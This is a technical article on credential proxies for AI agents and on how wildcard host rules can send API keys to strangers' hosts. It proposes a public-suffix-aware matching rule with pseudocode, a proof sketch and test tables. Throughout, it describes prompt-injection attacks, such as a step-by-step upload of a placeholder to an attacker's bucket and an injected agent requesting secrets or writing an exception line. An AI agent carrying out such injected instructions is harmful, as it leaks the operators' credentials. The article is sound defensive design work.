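LangSmith's proxy can request a credential from the operator's server. Loganathan explains that when a sandbox contacts a matching host, the proxy sends that server the host name and port, and the server returns the headers to add. If the server fails or returns an error, the proxy rejects the request. An operator could use this to check each host against the public suffix list without waiting for LangSmith to do so. The proxy also caches the server's responses, so the operator would first have to confirm that the cache stores a separate response for each host.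 Otherwise a token approved for one host could be sent to the next host that matches the rule.

### Where in the request the secret goes

On shared storage services, an attacker normally can't read the headers of incoming requests, so a key in a header has some protection. But all three main products can also put a secret outside the headers.

fnox can put it in the query string, which is part of the request's address. fnox warns that such addresses often end up in server logs and recommends a header where the service accepts one. With a query rule for `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, the log could be the one an attacker keeps for their own bucket.

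OpenShell can put a secret in a request body of up to 256 KiB if the body is JSON, text or a web form. This option is off by default. If an operator turned it on for `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, the attack would need no log:

1. The attacker creates a bucket that accepts uploads from anyone.
2. The injected agent uploads a text file containing only the placeholder.
3. OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real key on the way out.
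4. The attacker opens the file.

Allowing only an exact host name would not prevent the same attack through a Google Form, because a placeholder typed into an answer would arrive as the real key.

Infisical lets the operator choose among the path, query, headers and body for each placeholder, and calls this choice "the security boundary". Some services leave no choice, such as Telegram, which expects its token in the path. An operator who needs one of these settings should use it only with an exact host and check whether other customers can receive data through that host.

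Infisical also has an option that needs no placeholder. The proxy writes the real key into a header, overwriting whatever the agent put there. This stops a prompt-injected agent from using the attacker's API key, which even an exact host rule can't prevent. The protection covers only the headers the operator has configured, so a service that also accepts a key in the URL may still be vulnerable.

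### Path limits and short-lived keys

Path limits were a weak protection for cookies because a server could set a cookie for any path. They are more effective in a credential proxy because the operator sets the path, the proxy checks it on every request, and the agent can't widen it.

The main example in fnox's manual sends a GitHub token only with GET, POST and PATCH requests to `/repos/example/**` on api.github.com. A prompt-injected agent can't use the token to delete a repository or change someone else's. Loganathan's example for LangSmith is looser and allows `/repos/*` and `/user`. It would add the token to a request that posts a company's private code as a comment in an attacker's repository.

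On a shared host like api.github.com, the path can therefore separate one owner from another, as the registrable domain does among host names. GitHub decides who controls `/repos/example`, much as a registry decides who controls example.com. This works only because GitHub runs the host. A path limit adds no protection to `*.azure-api.net`, because an attacker's server can answer requests for `/repos/example/` or any other path the rule requires.

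Products compare paths in different ways. For logins to self-hosted software registries, Docker requires an exact match with the full path of an approved login address, so `/jwt/auth` does not cover `/jwt/auth/`. Vercel offers a prefix test, under which `/v1` also covers `/v10`, though its example avoids this by ending the prefix with a slash. Vercel also offers regular expressions, but these can match anywhere in a path unless the operator anchors them at the start and end.

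The proxy and the server must also parse the path the same way. In a web address, `%2F` is an encoded slash. If the proxy treats it as ordinary text and the server decodes it, they end up with different paths, much as GitHub's server and its users' browsers once ended up with different cookie names. OpenShell rejects `%2F` in paths by default, but operators can allow it for services that need it, such as the npm package registry, where a package's address can contain `/@scope%2Fname`.

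The tools also differ in how they handle a request outside the permitted path. fnox refuses it, while Vercel forwards it without the key unless the operator adds a final rule to reject it. Vercel's default protects the key, but the agent can still send other data to that host. OpenShell can exclude particular actions from a broad permission. One of NVIDIA's examples lets an agent write to GitHub but blocks it from submitting pull request reviews or changing branch protection.

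Temporary credentials reduce the harm if a host rule fails. From version 1.46.0, fnox can create one when a request first needs it and revoke it when the agent's program exits, if the service supports this. Infisical can also create a separate temporary credential for each agent session. An attacker who receives a temporary credential has less time to use it, but the proxy replaces each one when it expires, and the same wildcard will send the replacements to the attacker too.

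### Rules and secrets that an agent asks for

Agents often discover partway through a task that they need a key or a host. Since version 1.45.0, an fnox user can let an agent ask for a missing secret. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, fnox opens a one-time page on the user's computer where the user types the value, and the agent learns only that fnox has stored it. The link expires after ten minutes, and the feature is off by default.

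Inside the credential proxy, the agent can prompt the user for a secret's value only if the secret already has a rule, so the agent can't choose where the value may go. A broad rule removes much of this protection. If the operator has written `*.azure-api.net`, a prompt-injected agent can ask for the missing key and then send it to an attacker's API under that domain.

If an add-on requests a credential and nobody is there to approve it, as in an automated build, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential. That is the right default, since a task that fails because it lacks a credential can be run again.

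Codex is looser about network access, since software built around its proxy can allow requests to hosts outside the allowlist if the user has already approved the command that makes them. For instance, a user who approved all uses of `curl` could in effect approve every host that curl contacts, except those on the deny list. Command approval would be a poor basis for releasing a secret, because a prompt-injected agent can run an approved program with an address the attacker chose.

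Like a setup tool, a proxy that lets agents propose host rules should offer only the exact host. A prompt-injected agent would benefit from a wildcard, and a tired user may approve one to see fewer prompts. The approval prompt also needs to identify shared domains. A user at Acme could easily approve acme-support.azure-api.net, thinking it was one of the company's own servers, unless the prompt warned that any Microsoft customer could have created it.

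## A suffix-aware matching rule for credentials

A credential proxy could check wildcard rules against the public suffix list, so that operators would not need to know which domains unrelated parties share. None of the agent proxies covered so far is documented as doing this, so the matching rule below is a proposal, built from parts that browsers and certificate authorities already use.

Under this rule, a wildcard releases a secret only if the host and the wildcard base have the same registrable domain. The proxy checks the base when it loads the rule and checks the host on every request.

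### The procedure

When the proxy loads a rule, it does the following:

```
load_rule(pattern):
    if pattern contains no asterisk:
        return exact rule for canonical(pattern)

    if pattern is not "*." followed by a name without asterisks:
        reject: unsupported wildcard
    base = canonical(the part after "*.")

    if base is an IP address:
        reject: an address cannot have a wildcard
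    if the suffix list is missing or fails its startup test:
        reject: wildcards need the list
    if base is a public suffix, or the list contains "*." + base:
        reject: unrelated parties can get names under base

    beneath = all list entries that end in "." + base
    if beneath is not empty:
        warn: customers may share parts of base (show beneath)
    return wildcard rule for base
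```

The `canonical` function puts a name into the single form that the cookie libraries so often failed to enforce, with lower-case letters and no port or final dot. On each request, the proxy then decides whether a rule covers the destination:

```
may_release(rule, host):
    host = canonical(host)
    if rule is exact:
        return host == rule.host

    if host is an IP address, or the suffix list is unavailable:
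        return no
    if host == rule.base:
        return no
    if the last labels of host are not the labels of rule.base:
        return no

    h = registrable_domain(host)
    b = registrable_domain(rule.base)
    return yes if h and b both exist and are equal, otherwise no
```

Exact rules skip the suffix test because an operator who writes alice.github.io has already chosen a single host. Skipping the test also lets an exact rule cover a host that is itself a public suffix, such as s3.amazonaws.com, which has no registrable domain to compare.

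A wildcard in this procedure matches names at any depth. Developers who want it to match only one label can add a line that compares label counts.

Checking the base has a precedent in network firewalls. In *New use case*, Ahuja (2024) told the list's maintainers that Chaser Systems had begun checking the wildcards in its firewall customers' allowlists. Ahuja had long resisted offering wildcards because users wanted to put an asterisk in everything and treat the job as finished.

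Chaser Systems had to write its own parser because most suffix libraries accept only complete host names, but its customers could write patterns such as `*.s3.*.amazonaws.com`. The proposed rule is easier to implement because it allows only one asterisk, at the front of the pattern. But two of its checks still need the public suffix list's raw entries, which many libraries don't expose.

One of these checks looks for an entry consisting of `*.` and the base. Google's Cloud Run gives customers' programs names under run.app, and the list covers them with the entry `*.run.app`. On a strict reading, run.app is not a public suffix. A proxy without this check would accept the rule `*.run.app` and then refuse every request, since every host below run.app matches an entry longer than the base. Rejecting the rule at once loses nothing and saves the operator a puzzling failure.

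Some companies expect a wildcard to cover the parent domain anyway. Oracle submitted `*.customer-oci.com` and, according to a comment in Mozilla's list, meant to include customer-oci.com too, "due to wildcards implicitly including the current label".

The warning about suffixes beneath the base is the other check that needs raw entries. It has to show them because they vary so much in importance. For `*.amazonaws.com` there are hundreds, covering storage buckets, rented servers and customers' APIs. For `*.salesforce.com`, the list has an entry for what looks like a test system, `*.001.test.code-builder-stg.platform.salesforce.com`. An operator can reasonably ignore the Salesforce warning but should probably narrow the Amazon rule.

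### Why the proxy also checks each request

If a base such as amazonaws.com is not a public suffix, the rule loads, but some hosts under that base may still belong to strangers. Comparing registrable domains provably identifies every such host that the public suffix list covers.

If the host lies under the base and the base has *n* labels, the host's last *n* labels are identical to the base. The list's lookup procedure compares labels from the right, so an entry with *n* labels or fewer matches either both names or neither. Only an entry with more than *n* labels can match the host alone.

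Now take the entry that determines the host's public suffix, and call it the governing entry.

- **It has *n* labels or fewer.** It also matches the base. Nothing else can take priority for the base, since every entry that matches the base matches the host too. The same entry therefore governs both names, and they have the same registrable domain.
- **It has more than *n* labels.** The host's registrable domain then has more than *n* labels, or doesn't exist because the host is itself a public suffix. The base's registrable domain has at most *n* labels, so the two cannot be equal.

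The registrable domains therefore differ exactly when an entry longer than the base governs the host.

The rule `*.amazonaws.com` has a base of two labels. The host `sqs.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com` matches only `com` on the public suffix list, which has fewer labels than the base, so the proxy releases the key. The list also contains `execute-api.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, which has four labels, more than the base, so the proxy withholds the key from customers' hosts under that suffix.

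The request-time test matters much less in products where an asterisk covers exactly one label, such as fnox and Infisical. A matching host in these products has only one label more than the base, so a longer governing entry must be the host's own name, as with s3.amazonaws.com under `*.amazonaws.com`. The company that runs the suffix normally controls that name, so the test would rarely stop an attacker. The check on the base provides nearly all the protection.

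Even they should keep the test, because it catches a base that is added to the public suffix list after the proxy has loaded the rule. The base then has no registrable domain, so `may_release` returns "no" for every host under it.

### Exception entries

The proof also holds for the list's exception entries, as long as the proxy counts all their labels. The Cook Islands' domain, .ck, has two entries in Mozilla's list, `*.ck` and `!www.ck`. The first makes names such as co.ck public suffixes, and the second exempts www.ck, which has an ordinary owner.

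| Rule | Host | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `*.ck` | www.ck | The proxy rejects the rule when it loads, because `*.ck` is an entry |
| `*.co.ck` | shop.co.ck | The proxy rejects the rule when it loads, because co.ck is a public suffix |
| `*.www.ck` | api.www.ck | The exception governs both names, so both have the registrable domain www.ck and the proxy releases the key |

Suffix libraries sometimes mishandle wildcard and exception entries. A library that ignored exceptions would treat www.ck as a public suffix, so the proxy would reject `*.www.ck` and the owner would have to list exact hosts. A library that ignored wildcard entries would treat co.ck as one party's domain, so the proxy would send a key for `*.co.ck` to anybody with a name there. Developers should test wildcard entries first because mishandling them can expose keys.

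### Eleven rules and hosts

The next table applies the procedure to the copy of Mozilla's list dated 1 August 2025. "Stranger" means a host that an attacker could have obtained by becoming a customer or registering a name. A false refusal withholds a key from a host the operator wanted to reach, and a false approval sends a key to a stranger.

| Rule | Host | Who controls the host | Governing entry | Result | Verdict |
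|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*.example.com` | api.example.com | the operator's provider | `com` | released | correct |
| `*.co.uk` | attacker.co.uk | a stranger | `co.uk` | rule rejected | correct |
| `*.github.io` | attacker.github.io | a stranger | `github.io` | rule rejected | correct |
| `*.githubusercontent.com` | raw.githubusercontent.com | GitHub | `githubusercontent.com` | rule rejected | **false refusal** |
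| `*.amazonaws.com` | abc.execute-api.us-west-2.amazonaws.com | a stranger | `execute-api.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` | withheld on request | correct |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | sqs.us-east-1.amazonaws.com | Amazon | `us-east-1.amazonaws.com` | withheld on request | **false refusal** |
| `*.core.windows.net` | attacker.blob.core.windows.net | a stranger | `blob.core.windows.net` | withheld on request | correct |
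| `*.googleapis.com` | us-central1-aiplatform.googleapis.com | Google | `googleapis.com` | rule rejected | **false refusal** |
| `*.corp` | vault.corp | the operator's company | none (default rule) | rule rejected | **false refusal** |
| `*.on.aws` | abc.lambda-url.us-west-2.on.aws | a stranger | `aws` | released | **false approval** |
| `*.atlassian.net` | attacker.atlassian.net | a stranger | `net` | released | **false approval** |

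These are deliberately awkward cases, so the proportion of errors is not an estimate of how often the rule would fail in practice.

The false refusals are easy to fix. An operator who needs raw.githubusercontent.com can write that name in full. The Google host can also be listed in full, although a service with dozens of regional hosts needs a long list. Even if the proxy accepted partial wildcards, the rule would still refuse `*-aiplatform.googleapis.com`, the narrower pattern that NVIDIA documents for that service, because its base is also googleapis.com.

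The false approvals differ in how much harm they do. Amazon's Lambda service runs customers' own programs at names containing `lambda-url`, so an attacker's program would receive the key in the request. The operator would have seen a warning, though, because the list has other entries under on.aws, such as `transfer-webapp.us-west-2.on.aws`. The atlassian.net rule produces no warning, but Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, gives each customer a name under that domain and runs the servers itself, so a key in a header would normally reach only Atlassian.

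Some of the Amazon results may differ with a newer copy of the public suffix list. Cygwin's *publicsuffix-list/-dafsa 20260129* (2026) mentions a batch of Amazon submissions from the last quarter of 2025.

### Which part of the list to use

A proxy that used only the ICANN division would avoid some false refusals, but it would miss most shared parent domains. The next table compares four possible checks on the eleven pairs:

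| Check | Correct | Keys wrongly withheld | Keys wrongly sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix check | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| ICANN division, base and host | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Both divisions, base only | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both divisions, base and host | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The full check gives no more correct answers than having no check, but it makes different mistakes. Without a check, six keys go to strangers. The full check reduces that to two but blocks four requests that should have worked. An operator can fix a failed request but can't take back a stolen key, so the full check is clearly better.

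A rule that uses only the ICANN division prevents just one of the six leaks, the one under co.uk. It still releases keys to attacker.github.io and to strangers' hosts at Amazon and Microsoft, the kinds of host an injected agent is most likely to contact.

### Keeping the list current

A proxy needs a bundled copy of the list, because it may run on a network that blocks downloads. But the bundled copy gets older as the program does. One release of Go's suffix package contains the list from 6 February 2026, so a proxy built with that release in December 2026 would start with a copy ten months old.

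The proxy should therefore also download new copies where it can, at most once a day, as the Public Suffix List project asks. Each copy starts with a version line that includes the date, so the proxy can refuse a copy older than the one it has. It can also log the version whenever it withholds a key. If a rule worked in March and failed in April, the operator can then see which version of the list caused the change.

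In McQuistin and colleagues' sample, a copy of the public suffix list about six months old put almost no names in the wrong group, so six months is a reasonable age at which to warn the operator. But that figure describes ordinary web traffic, and an attacker who knows about a recent gap in the copy can target it directly. A proxy that protects valuable keys therefore has good reason to be stricter.

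Updates can also remove protection, as when the entry for cloudapp.azure.com disappeared. A wildcard releases a key only if no entry longer than its base governs the host, so adding an ordinary or wildcard entry can turn a release into a refusal but never the reverse. A proxy can therefore keep using entries missing from the newest copy of the list until an operator reviews them. It shouldn't do this with exception entries, which can turn a refusal into a release.

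If the proxy keeps old entries and a hosting company stops giving out subdomains and leaves the list, the proxy will go on rejecting wildcards for the company's domain until somebody clears the old entry. That drawback seems acceptable for keys.

### Refusals, warnings and recorded exceptions

A proxy should by default refuse a wildcard rule whose base is a public suffix, such as `*.github.io`, because the suffix list is direct evidence that other parties can get names there. Only warning the operator would avoid all the false refusals, but automated deployments often load rules with nobody watching, and people who see many warnings stop reading them.

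Listed suffixes beneath the base domain justify a warning but not rejection. The request-time test already protects the listed parts of the domain, and rejecting `*.salesforce.com` because of one test system would annoy operators without protecting many keys. The warning is still useful because a domain with some listed customer areas may well have unlisted ones too, as on.aws does.

Operators will sometimes have a good reason to override a refusal. A company that names its internal machines vault.corp and wiki.corp might want one rule for all of them. It could record the exception in the rule itself:

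```
secret     = "INTERNAL_TOKEN"
host       = "*.corp"
exception  = "corp"
reason     = "internal names, answered only by our own DNS servers"
approved   = "security team, 2026-12-01"
review     = "2027-06-01"
```

The exception should apply to one rule and one suffix. A global setting that turned off the suffix check would be easier to build, but an operator who used it to allow `*.corp` would also allow `*.github.io`.

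The proxy applies an exception by repeating the lookup while ignoring only that entry. With an exception for `us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, the rule `*.amazonaws.com` would match Amazon's message service in that region. The proxy still wouldn't release a key to a customer's API there, because `execute-api.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` has its own, longer entry. A top-level name such as `corp` is a public suffix by default and has no entry to ignore, so the proxy would apply an exception for it by treating `corp` itself as the registrable domain for that rule.

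Before recording an exception, the operator should find out why the entry exists. Ruhr University Bochum, for example, put its main domains, rub.de and ruhr-uni-bochum.de, on the list, presumably because different people run the sites under them. Somebody there who wrote `*.rub.de` for an agent would get a refusal, and might mistake it for an error because the university owns every name. The same caution applies to googleapis.com, where Google's storage customers can reach their buckets at names they chose.

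The agent must not be able to write exceptions, because a prompt injection could then undo the whole check by getting the agent to add one line to the exception file. fnox's optional sandbox shows one way to prevent this. It hides fnox's configuration files from the agent and stops the agent from creating new ones, which fnox would later read outside the sandbox. An exception file needs both protections.

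### Exact hosts for secrets, wildcards for the network

A simpler policy needs no suffix list. The operator may use wildcards to decide which hosts an agent can reach, but must give the full name of every host that receives a secret.

The examples in fnox's manual can be combined so that one rule sends a GitHub token only to `api.github.com`, while a separate list of hosts that never receive credentials contains `*.githubusercontent.com`. The agent can then download files from any of GitHub's content hosts. The suffix-aware rule would reject that wildcard for a secret, but the wildcard does little harm here because fnox doesn't substitute any secrets into those connections.

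The network wildcard can still let other data out. fnox doesn't inspect or log connections to the hosts on this list, so an operator who relies on a wildcard there has no record of what the agent sent.

Allowlist formats designed for network access can also be too loose for secrets. Coder's *rules engine*, a manual page for a firewall around AI agents, describes rules that can specify a domain, a method and a path. If a rule omits one of these, it matches any value for that field. A rule with only `method=GET` therefore allows GET requests to any host. This is defensible for letting an agent read the web, but in a host rule for a secret, a missing host should be an error.

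The exact-host policy would make no mistakes on the eleven pairs if the operator had listed the five hosts the agent needed. It would also remain correct if the public suffix list were out of date or missing, or if a cloud company opened a new region. The comparison takes one line of code, which leaves much less room for the errors found in cookie libraries.

The difficulty is knowing all the hosts in advance. For most commercial APIs this is easy because the provider documents them, and Docker needs only six names for GitHub. An operator can also start with one host, run the agent, and find the missing hosts in fnox's log, which records each refused request and the reason. The operator has to look up each name before adding it, because a prompt-injected agent's attempts to reach an attacker's server will appear in the same log.

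Some hosts don't exist when the operator writes the rule. For example, a software company might create a temporary copy of its website for every proposed change, at names such as pr-1234.preview.example.com, and want an agent to test each one. The rule `*.preview.example.com` suits this case because the company creates every name under it, and the suffix check confirms that the public suffix list has no boundary between the host and preview.example.com.

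Exact hosts are therefore the better default for secrets, especially for other companies' services. The suffix-aware rule is most useful for an operator's own domains, and for products that already accept wildcards and can't withdraw them without breaking customers' setups. Such a product could have one release that logs what the new check would refuse without blocking it, so customers have time to replace their riskiest rules.

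### Customers who share a host

The suffix test compares only host names, so it can't separate Alice's and Bob's repositories on api.github.com. An exact rule can't either, but a path limit can.

Some services separate customers only by information inside the request, such as an account number or a form ID. For these, the operator has to rely on the key's own permissions, for example by creating a key that can read only one project.

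### Shared domains missing from the list

Small hosting companies may not qualify for the public suffix list, and large ones may have good reasons to stay off it. A company whose login cookie must work on every customer's subdomain can't list the parent domain without breaking that login. The application form in the Public Suffix List's *mirroring publicsuffix/list* also warns that the volunteers give the lowest priority to requests to undo an entry. Staying off the list may be right for the company's website, but it leaves a proxy without the information it needs.

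Operators can partly make up for this with a local list of domains on which only exact rules may release a secret:

```
exact_only = ["atlassian.net", "on.aws", "googleusercontent.com"]
```

For each request, the proxy would check whether the host was one of these names or a subdomain of one, and if so would ignore wildcard rules. This corrects both false approvals in the table.

Adding the same names as ordinary public suffixes would be less reliable, because an entry at the wrong depth can leave different customers under the same registrable domain. Suppose an operator added on.aws as a suffix and had the rule `*.lambda-url.us-west-2.on.aws`. The rule's base and an attacker's host below it would both have the registrable domain us-west-2.on.aws, so the proxy would still release the key. The `exact_only` list avoids this mistake because it covers every host below a listed name, at any depth.

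The makers of credential proxies could ship such a list for the large cloud companies and add to it as researchers report gaps. They could include doubtful cases, since an operator affected by a wrong entry would only have to write out a full host name. The list would still miss small hosting companies that nobody has reported.

### Subdomains in the wrong hands

The suffix test can't detect a subdomain takeover, because the host's registrable domain stays the same. It also can't detect a badly maintained server that an attacker has broken into.

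The rules `*.example.com` and `*.api.example.com` have the same registrable domain, and the suffix test treats them alike, but the narrower rule is safer. The first might cover hundreds of hosts, including old marketing sites, and the second perhaps a dozen. To use wildcards safely, a company can reserve a branch such as `api.example.com` for its own servers and never point a name under it at an outside hosting service.

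A stricter proxy could also look up the host in the DNS and withhold the key if the name is an alias for a host under another registrable domain. Many subdomain takeovers depend on such an alias, so this check would stop some of them. But it would also refuse legitimate hosts, because companies use the same kind of alias for services they run at cloud and content delivery providers. And it would miss a stranger who had taken over an abandoned IP address, because no alias is involved.
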